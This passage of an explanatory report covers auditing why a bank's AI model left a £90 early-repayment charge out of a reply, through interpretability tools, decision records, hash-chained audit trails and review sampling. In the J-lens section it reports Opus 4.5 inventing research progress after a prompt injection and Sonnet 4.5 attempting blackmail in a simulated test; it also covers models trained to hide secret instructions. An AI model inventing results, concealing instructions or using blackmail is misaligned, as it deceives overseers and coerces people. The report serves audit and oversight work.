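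Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested probing and steering along a range of directions between these two, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing was. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not fully apply to instructions. To keep the comparison fair, they fixed how much each intervention changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. The bank's provider would need a similar control, because steering strongly enough in almost any direction will change a reply.

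Steering experiments also need a check that the replies changed in the intended way. *Don't Ask* (2026), which used probes for states that models report about themselves, had an outside judge model compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one steered toward the named state. The judge was correct 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and concept, and its accuracy rose with stronger steering in 30 of 32 cases. This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that they caused any particular unsteered answer.

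### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features within the model contributed to a possible next word. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, which applied it to an 18-layer language model.

1. Researchers train a replacement for the model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts that process information at each token. The replacement, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates their output using features of which only a few are active at a time.
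2. They run the original model on the prompt and record the pattern of its attention weights. According to *Paper of the Day*, they then hold this pattern and the model's rescaling factors fixed, so that features affect one another only by simple addition.
3. They add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
4. They trace the score of a candidate word back through the features to the prompt.
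5. They change some of the features in the original model and check that the output moves as the graph predicts.

Because the effects add up, the score for "but" at the crucial point in the mortgage reply would be

$$\text{score}(\text{"but"}) = \sum_i a_i w_i + \text{errors},$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of a feature and $w_i$ its effect on the word. In an invented graph, a feature for charges might contribute +1.2 and a feature for brevity −2.0. This would be direct evidence of suppression, and neither a probe nor a transcript could supply it.

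The transcoder captures only part of the computation. In Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest transcoder predicted the same next word as the original model on 50% of prompts. Error terms make up the difference for the prompt under study, but they have no readable meaning, so a graph with large errors explains little. Anthropic describes the graphs as partial. The method also holds the attention pattern fixed, which is a problem for studying constraints because whether the reply drew on the sentence about the charge depends largely on attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention as well.

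In the best-known result on planning, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before writing any of the second, the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. An auditor could similarly look for a representation of the charge before the point where the reply would have stated it. However, explaining why a model left a word out is harder than finding a word it planned and then wrote.

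### Translating activations into text

Someone has to decide what to look for with a probe or interpret hundreds of features in a graph. Other methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary English.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers insert that model's activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Training used about a million examples, including questions about system prompts. The researchers built oracles for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

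The test closest to a hidden constraint used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to obey encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered the secret 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that hinted at a secret word, the oracle succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of that kind. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method without access to the model's internals did better than the oracle.

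If the bank asked an oracle whether the assistant was under a length limit, a "yes" might only show that the oracle had recovered the customer's message from the activations. A "no" would also be weak evidence, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested steered oracles and found that their stated confidence doesn't solve this problem. It describes other researchers' partial remedy of asking several times and keeping only answers that agree often enough.

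A natural language autoencoder doesn't need examples with known answers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains the reasoning: nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Instead, one model describes the activation $h$ in English, and a second uses only that description to rebuild it as $\hat h$. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained,

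$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reached 0.6 to 0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares lists of numbers and never checks a claim. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the description is true. The descriptions often get the theme right and the details wrong, for example by naming a king who isn't in a passage about his dynasty. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims doesn't fall with training. For the mortgage reply, a reviewer might reasonably follow up a description that mentioned an early repayment charge,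 but shouldn't rely on the percentage it gave.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. In the rhyme example, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made matching changes, rebuilt the activation from each version, and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. They also used the method to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 had answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with replies in the original language. A provider could look for the source of a trained reluctance to quote charges in the same way, using the descriptions as leads and checking the training data for evidence.

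### A constraint can be present and unused

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give some of the clearest evidence that a model can represent something without using it for the task at hand. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the effect of small changes in an activation on the final layer, over 1,000 prompts:

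$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's final step gives a ranked list of words. The part of the activation that these words describe has been compared to the global workspace, which, in a theory of the brain, makes a few items available to many processes at once. This part accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

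The lens was tested by swapping concepts. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

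In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal representation. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" had been equally readable in the lens in both tasks, but the representation affected only the first. A concept's absence from the lens is just as hard to interpret. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, no character count appeared in the lens, yet Claude broke the lines in the right places.

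A third result resembles the point in the mortgage reply where "and" could have been "but". The researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option it had previously ranked lower. Although "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases.

In one audit described in the paper, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. It left them out of its reply and reported invented research progress instead. While the model was reading the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model omitted the results because it had recognised a prompt injection, a malicious instruction planted in outside text. This is plausible, but it rests on their reading of one transcript, and they did not test it with an intervention. They did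 intervene in a simulated test of whether Sonnet 4.5 would resort to blackmail. When they removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

For the mortgage reply, "charge" or "fee" would probably appear somewhere in the lens output, since the policy was in the context. The tokens listed at the word "and" would be more informative, but the lens covers only single tokens and doesn't show how concepts relate, so "charge" could come from "she owes a charge" or from "she owes no charge".

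### Why a cause is not a justification

If the provider reports that a feature for brevity outweighed the model's representation of the £90 charge, a supervisor could accept that this happened and still reject it as a reason for leaving out the charge. To justify the omission, the bank would need a rule, adopted by someone with the authority, that lets a customer's word limit take priority over disclosing a charge. The register contains no such rule. Training and the prompt set the relative strength of the two features, and nobody at the bank approved it.

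Even a sensible internal cause doesn't justify a response unless a rule supports it. An operator could defend Opus 4.5's silence about the fabricated search results by citing a policy of ignoring injected text. That defence doesn't depend on anyone having read the activations, and it wouldn't cover the invented research progress.

### Who can look inside

| Method | What it could add about the charge | What it requires |
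|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether the model represented a charge as due | Activations and labelled examples |
| Steering, or removing a feature | Whether a feature changes how often replies state the charge | The ability to change activations during a run |
| Attribution graph | What raised or lowered the score for "but" | The model's weights and a trained transcoder |
| Oracle or autoencoder | Hypotheses to test | Activations and specially trained copies of the model |
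| J-lens | Words the model was disposed to use | The weights, to compute one matrix per layer |

Providers can use all of these methods on their own models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The bank can't use any of them because it rents its model.

Organisations that run open models can use free tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for building attribution graphs, and the library's software page, *circuit-tracer*, lists interventions for checking them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model. An oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and one for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on a newer type. But studying an open model wouldn't explain a reply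 from the bank's closed model.

An outside auditor could run approved tools on the provider's systems or submit the saved context to the provider for analysis. The provider would have to keep the old model version available and let the auditor choose the tests. If the provider chose the tests and released only a summary, the bank would have another explanation it couldn't check.

Supporters of routine inspection can point to its falling compute requirements and growing use. The J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer once the matrices exist. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring models' internals, reports that researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended attribution graphs. In an automated test, agents with autoencoders were better than agents without them at finding the root cause of a fault planted in a model. Demand for inspection may also grow as models such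 as GPT-6 Astra write less human-readable reasoning.

The sceptical case is that these tools suggest possible explanations without confirming them, which is not enough for a decision record. Most of the success rates are between 50% and 75%, on tasks that researchers designed. Each new model needs its own probes, transcoder or oracle. Work outside the large laboratories is often much narrower. For example, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* draws its evidence from short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B, a small model. None of the supervisory texts that apply to the bank requires it to identify the internal cause of a single reply.

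Inspection will probably become routine in providers' tests of whole models well before it does in records of individual replies. In a case about a £90 charge, a replay test is cheaper and shows more directly what the bank can change. Inspection is easier to justify when an omission could cause serious harm, or when someone suspects that a model is concealing what it represents.

### What a probe could add to the mortgage case

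Suppose the provider agrees to run the probe for the charge on the customer's reply, at the word "and". Before seeing the result, the bank thinks it equally likely that the model had or hadn't registered that a charge was due. In tests, the probe gave a positive reading in 90% of cases where the model had registered a charge and 20% where it hadn't. After a positive reading, the probability would be

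$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82.$$

After a negative reading, it would fall to about 0.11. A positive reading would therefore count against the theory that the model took 10% of the wrong balance in this reply. The replay tests couldn't show that, because they measured other replies.

The 90% and 20% figures are hard to establish because the provider can label a test case only when the reply shows what the model worked out, either by stating a charge or by explaining that none is due. The reply the customer received did neither, and the probe may be less reliable on such replies.

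A positive reading wouldn't show that the word limit suppressed the charge. To test that, the provider could look for a direction that distinguishes requests for short answers from other requests, remove it while leaving the prompt unchanged, and generate 20 new replies. It would also need to generate 20 replies with a random direction of the same size removed. If the charge appeared only in the replies with the brevity direction removed, the bank would have good evidence that the limit suppressed the charge through that direction. Adding the direction for charges would be a much weaker test, because it could make the model mention them even if nothing had suppressed them.

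None of these results would change the verdict on M-01 or the £90 the customer paid. They might affect the wording of a new instruction. A model that overlooks charges may need a reminder to check for them, while one that drops them for brevity may need an instruction that lets it exceed the length limit. If the bank's software adds a fixed sentence from the register whenever the charge is missing, the repair is the same in either case.

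## Writing, keeping and reviewing the decision record

For the mortgage reply, the bank now has the saved request, a verdict on each of four constraints, ten explanations from the model and the results of 60 replayed requests. A supervisor who opens the file next year will need to find all of this in one place and see which parts the bank observed, which it tested and which are only the model's explanations.

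### The fields

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) offers a test for what a decision record must contain. The paper concerns decisions such as whether to release an image for a campaign, but the test also suits an assistant's reply. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the outcome, see how far anyone may rely on it, derive it again (or see why that isn't possible) and challenge it. What the record states must also be true. A field belongs in the record if a reader would lose one of those four abilities without it. If the mortgage record left out the version of the overpayment policy, for example, a reader couldn't work out again whether a charge was due.

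| Field | What to enter | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint and version | The register entry in force when the assistant replied | Using today's version |
| Source | Document, version and section, or the customer's message | "Bank policy" |
| Presence in the context | Present, weakened or absent, with a pointer to the saved request | Judging from the transcript |
| Outcome in the response | Met, partly met, not met or not applicable, with the words that support the verdict | One score for the whole reply |
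| Claimed reason | The explanation in its original words, with its date and the question that prompted it | Rewriting it as a finding |
| Kind of evidence | Observed, claimed or tested | Leaving the reader to guess |
| Confidence | A separate entry for each finding | One figure for the whole record |
| Reviewer | Name, role, date and what that person had seen | A team's name |
| Action taken | Repair, redress, owner and deadline | "Noted" |

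The form should record confidence separately for each finding because the strength of the evidence varies. The bank can be almost certain that the policy text was in the saved request, since a program found the exact words. It can't assign a confidence figure to the model's explanation, even if the model repeats it many times. For a tested cause, the interval from the replay is the best measure available. The form should also accept "not established" as a reason, or reviewers will choose whichever listed reason seems closest.

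### The completed record for the mortgage reply

The dates and roles below are invented, and a real record would name the people. The first part covers the constraints.

| Constraint | Source | In the context? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-01, entry version 3: state the charge | Overpayment policy, version 7, section 2 | Yes, with the rate, the threshold and the word "balance" | Not met: no mention of a charge, a rate or a cost |
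| M-02, entry version 1: recommend no product | System prompt, version 12 | Yes | Met |
| M-03, entry version 1: refer to an adviser | System prompt, version 12 | Yes | Met |
| U-01: at most 60 words | Customer's message, 14 September 2026 | Yes | Met: 30 words |

The second part holds the evidence about the omission.

| Kind | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The customer owed £120,000 and asked about overpaying £15,000, so a charge of £90 applied. She paid it that afternoon. | Very high |
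| Observed | The policy text reached the model, no second model took over, and the bank's software didn't cut the reply. | Very high |
| Model's claim, 16 September | Asked why it had not mentioned the charge, the model answered "not relevant" six times in ten, the word limit three times and the adviser once. | None assigned. "Not relevant" is false as a justification, because M-01 applied. |
| Tested, 17 September | Replies stated the charge in 4 of 20 unchanged runs and 17 of 20 without the word limit, a difference of 65 points (41 to 89). | High that the limit makes this omission more likely with this model and context |
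| Tested, 17 September | Without the adviser instruction, replies stated the charge in 5 of 20 runs, a difference of 5 points (−21 to 31). | No conclusion |
| Inferred from the tests | The word limit caused the omission in this reply. | Fairly high: at face value, at least 81% of such omissions wouldn't have happened without the limit |
| Not established | Whether the model states the charge within 60 words when the customer asks about cost; whether rewording the limit changes the result; what happened inside the model | |

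The third part records what people decided.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The reply breached M-01, probably because of the 60-word limit. No approved rule lets a word limit take priority over a charge. |
| Reviewer | Conduct reviewer, 18 September, who read the policy, question and reply before the model's explanation |
| Accepted by | Mortgage policy manager, owner of M-01, 21 September |
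| Redress | Refund £90 and tell the customer what the reply should have said |
| Repair | The software adds the charge whenever M-01 applies and the reply lacks it. Version 13 of the system prompt will let the assistant exceed a length limit to state a charge. |
| Still to do | The mortgage policy manager will arrange the two missing replay tests, and 20 runs with version 13, by 28 September |
| Challenge | The customer can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service |

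The bank can pay the refund as soon as a person has confirmed the verdict on M-01, whatever the cause. The repair partly depends on the cause, because version 13 may need different wording if the missing tests show that rewording the limit is enough to bring the charge back.

### Recording approvals and waivers as events

The mortgage record refers to version 12 of the system prompt, and a supervisor may ask who approved that version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a three-layer trail designed for such questions.

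The first layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code attached to the tools an organisation already uses. When a training run ends, a new version goes live or a prompt template changes, an emitter writes a structured entry. People also write entries. An Approval authorises an action such as using a dataset or releasing a model. A RiskWaiver allows a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. An Attestation is a statement about, for example, licensing or whether an evaluation is complete. Each of these entries lists the person responsible, the reasons, the versions covered, any conditions and the supporting documents.

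The second layer is an append-only store. Software can add entries to it, but later changes leave evidence. The third is an interface that lets auditors check the store for alterations, reconstruct a timeline for one model or deployment, and export part of it. All entries share a few core fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event and identifiers for the model and deployment. An organisation can add its own rules, such as requiring an Approval before any deployment of a high-risk system.

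Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library to try the design. It attaches to common training and web-service software with a few lines of code, lets compliance staff enter approvals from a command line, and checks the stored file for alterations. The library shows the design is feasible, but the researchers didn't measure how much it slows a system down or test it with auditors, so its value in a real investigation is unproven.

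In one of their scenarios, which is close to the mortgage case, a bank's assistant guides a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The trail shows which model version, prompt template and settings were live and who had authorised them. They acknowledge that the bank would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to find out why this customer received that advice, because the trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. For a live reply, the library records hashes of the request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview of the text, which isn't enough for the bank to run a replay test.

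The bank can add decision records to the same trail, since every entry has a free-form field for details. Customers are still using version 12 of the prompt while the bank tests version 13. The head of compliance could sign a waiver that allows this until 30 September, provided the software adds the missing charge. If version 12 were still live in October, a search for expired waivers would find it.

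### A chain of three entries

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. If one character of the text changes, the hash changes completely, and finding another text with the same hash isn't feasible. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers its own content $e$ and the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_1 = H(\text{GENESIS}, e_1), \qquad h_2 = H(h_1, e_2), \qquad h_3 = H(h_2, e_3).$$

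The library uses the standard function SHA-256 for $H$ and the word "GENESIS" as a fixed starting value. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reply sent, request and response saved | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | M-01 not met | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | Finding accepted by the mortgage policy manager | b904 | 2fd8 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "M-01 met". The entry's recomputed hash is now 51aa, which doesn't match the stored b904. If the editor also changes the stored hash to 51aa, it won't match entry 3, which still lists b904 as the previous hash. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch either way.

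However, an editor with access to the whole file can also recompute entry 3, and the altered chain will pass the check. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues claim that recomputing the chain would reveal a truncated trail, but that is true only if the auditor has an independent copy of the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar chain for AI agents and makes the latest hash available so that operators can save it in an outside store that nobody can overwrite. The bank could instead send 2fd8 to its external auditor at the end of the day. The auditor could then detect later changes to those entries, but not a change made that afternoon, before the hash was sent.

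Even with an outside copy, the chain can't prove that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, or that every reply has an entry. Brandes cites a proof that records written only by the organisation under audit can't establish that nothing is missing. The bank can partly make up for this by comparing the number of logged requests with the number on the provider's bill. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that even an unaltered log may not show what its entries establish. An intact entry reading "M-01 not met" would be of little use if nobody had kept the wording of M-01.

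*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering, even for high-risk systems. The bank can therefore choose whether to use it.

### Full text, hashes and deletion

The bank has to decide whether to keep the full text of each request or only a hash. A hash takes little space, but an auditor can use it only to confirm that a text obtained elsewhere matches the original. An auditor who has only the hash can't recover the customer's question or run the request again.

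Ordinary hashes also protect short, predictable items poorly. If the bank logged the hash of a customer's balance in whole pounds, anyone with the log could hash every amount up to £1 million and find the match within seconds. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. They also suggest keeping any text that reviewers need, such as dropped constraints and full transcripts, in a separate store that is encrypted or restricted to certain staff.

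Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to log as little personal content as possible and to prefer metadata to raw text. This is sensible for questions about branch opening hours, but if the question is about a large overpayment, the bank could not then find the cause of an omission, so the restricted store is the better choice.

Customers' text can't stay in the log forever, and deleting an ordinary entry would break the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each entry's hash covers a digest of the text and the decision, but not the encrypted text itself. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted text and adds an entry recording the erasure, and the chain still verifies. The bank could still show that the reply had breached M-01 and who had accepted the finding, but it could no longer repeat the replay test.

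The bank would still have the counts from earlier tests. It could also keep a disguised copy of the request that omits the customer's name and changes the balance to £110,000 and the overpayment to £13,750, which keeps the ratio between them the same. Small edits can shift an uncertain answer, so the bank should run the disguised copy 20 times and keep it only if the assistant leaves out the charge about as often as it does with the original.

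### Access for outside auditors

An outside auditor needs to choose which replies to examine, because the bank could leave out its worst ones if it made the choice. The auditor also needs the daily hashes and permission to read the full text of the chosen records in the restricted store. The bank can hide details that aren't relevant to the test, such as the customer's address, as long as it logs what it hid. To keep its own staff from editing the evidence, the bank can follow *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which calls for database roles that let people add entries but not change or delete them.

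Some evidence is in the provider's logs, which the provider may refuse to share. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the provider instead publish a signed pointer, which is a signed reference to a log entry along with a few harmless fields such as the model version. The auditor can then confirm that the entry exists and matches the bank's file without seeing the rest. An auditor could use a pointer to establish which version of the model answered the mortgage question, but not to learn anything about the reasoning.

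The audit trail should also record who opened which evidence. This protects customers from curious employees and shows whether anyone has looked at the records.

### Choosing which replies to review

If a full review takes 30 minutes, reviewing all 4,000 replies a year about large overpayments would take 2,000 hours, more than one employee's working year. If 5% of the replies fail the check on M-01, limiting full records to those replies would cut this to 200 reviews and 100 hours.

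To find omissions that the judge model missed, the bank should also draw a random sample of all the replies to which M-01 applied, and have someone read them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the true failure rate were 5%. The chance of finding no failures in $n$ replies would be $0.95^n$, and this drops below 5% when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

If reviewers check 59 randomly chosen replies and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5% or more, a random sample of that size would contain no failures less than once in 20 attempts.

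Auditors have used rules of this kind for decades. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), guidance from the inspector general of the US housing department, sets a slightly higher minimum of 65 items at the same confidence and rate. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from an American accountancy guide, gives the limits for larger samples.

| Replies read, with no failures | Failure rate below | Omissions this would still allow in 4,000 replies |
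|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | Up to 200 |
| 150 | 2.0% | Up to 80 |
| 200 | 1.5% | Up to 60 |
| 300 | 1.0% | Up to 40 |

A limit of 5% is probably too loose for the charge, since it would allow 200 customers a year to receive the same bad answer. It might be strict enough for the referral to an adviser.

The bank should treat each requirement as a separate population, as HUD OIG does. If 2% of all questions concerned large overpayments, a sample of 59 replies from the assistant's whole traffic would contain about one relevant reply. Finding no errors in that sample would provide almost no evidence about M-01.

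If the sample contains one failure, the limit rises from 5% to about 8%. The bank can't discard that sample and draw another to get a clean result. HUD OIG requires auditors to report every exception they find. It also asks them to document the purpose of the test, the definition of a failure, the population, the sample size and the results, so that someone else can check the conclusion.

The calculation assumes readers notice every omission. If they notice only 80% of them, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the bank needs 74 clean replies instead of 59.

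### Reasons written to fill a form

A computer can check that somebody has filled in a form, but not whether the answers are any good. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented records, putting one defect in each version. A standard format check rejected every version in which a required field was missing and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the route of challenge were all blank. Further checks can catch some of these defects, but a well-formed record that is false will pass them all.

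Real statements of reasons can be just as empty. EU law requires online platforms to explain why they have restricted a user's content. Brandes examined one such explanation from each of 25 platforms, and 18 had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. A language model classified the explanations and Brandes checked the results, so the exact number is uncertain. A bank could easily end up with the same kind of entry, such as "Omission due to model behaviour", which would fill the field for the cause without helping a supervisor understand why the constraint was left out.

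Record-keeping can also change how people behave. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners. Most of those who had noticed a change described it as positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. A bank can apply the same rule to the people who approve its prompts. The Approval entry for version 12 of the prompt should contain the reasons its approver had at the time.

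The rule can't apply to the omission, because nobody decided to leave out the charge and every explanation of the cause came later. The bank can at least have its software save the observed facts when the assistant replies, and record the date and author of each later explanation.

### Reviewers who trust fluent explanations

The model's explanation is the entry most likely to mislead a reviewer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates a model's answers to difficult science and maths problems. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation and judged eight answers.

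| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

With only about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. A more relevant result for decision records is that people rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the model's actual reasoning. Yet a different model had written that argument after seeing the answer. A reviewer at the bank might likewise find "not relevant" more helpful than a table of replay results.

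Professionals also follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that, in a study of hiring and lending decisions, banking and personnel staff were just as likely to follow an AI system that wasn't programmed for fairness as one that was.

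Explanations can also help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers were more accurate in judging whom to trust when they had a model's explanations. Whether explanations help or harm may depend on their quality, which a reviewer usually can't judge from the text. Much of the research also uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so these figures can't be used to predict how often a bank's reviewers would go wrong.

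Replacing the reviewer with another language model brings different problems. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), well-written explanations of energy forecasts made model judges more confident but no more accurate. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), detailed accounts of how a task was done led some model reviewers to reject correct work. Lengthening the record doesn't reliably help either. When *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) required model reviewers to copy one more figure into their records, one model found the best answer in 34 of 288 cases, up from 24, while another dropped from 23 to 17.

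The most practical safeguard is to control the order in which a reviewer sees the evidence. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, requires reviewers to finish their own assessment before it shows them the AI's. The bank's reviewer could read the policy, the question and the reply, then enter a verdict and a likely cause before opening the model's explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends that reviewers give reasons whether they agree or disagree with a system, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements.

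### What the reviewer saw

An ordinary log would show that a reviewer approved the mortgage finding, but not what the approval was based on. TechTarget uses the term "decision trail" for a fuller record that includes the evidence available, what the reviewer saw, and what they accepted, edited or escalated. The log and the decision trail might look like this for the review on 18 September.

| Question | Log of events | Decision trail |
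|---|---|---|
| Who approved the finding, and when? | Conduct reviewer, 11:09 | Conduct reviewer, 11:09 |
| What was on the screen? | Not recorded | Question, reply and policy section 2 from 10:51; model's explanation and replay results from 11:02 |
| What did the reviewer think first? | Not recorded | "Not met. The model may have used the original loan." |
| What changed? | Not recorded | Likely cause changed to the word limit after the replay results |

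The event log could satisfy a security standard, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), that calls for a record of who approved an action, when they approved it, what the action involved and what resulted. However, only the decision trail would help a supervisor tell a real review from a formality. The paper also notes that the EU AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties.

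Evidence is useful only if someone reads it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that few people inspect the sources behind an AI's answer when they are using it for a task. According to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, review becomes a formality when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough.

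Reading the record alone may not be enough either. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI system that reviews scientific papers and logs its evidence. Two people checked 120 of its comments and found that the log entries supported 98.3% of the comments, but only 87.2% of those entries were faithful to the paper under review. A reviewer who compared the comments only with the log would have missed most of the errors. The bank's reviewers should therefore open the policy itself for at least some records, instead of relying on the summary in the file.

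The bank could track every click to see whether reviewers consult the policy, but Ojewale and colleagues warn against letting audit logs become a way to watch workers. A click log also couldn't show whether anyone read the policy after opening it. The bank would learn more by adding a few records with known mistakes to the queue, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends as a measure of vigilance. The bank also needs to know what share of these mistakes reviewers catch so that it can set its sample size.
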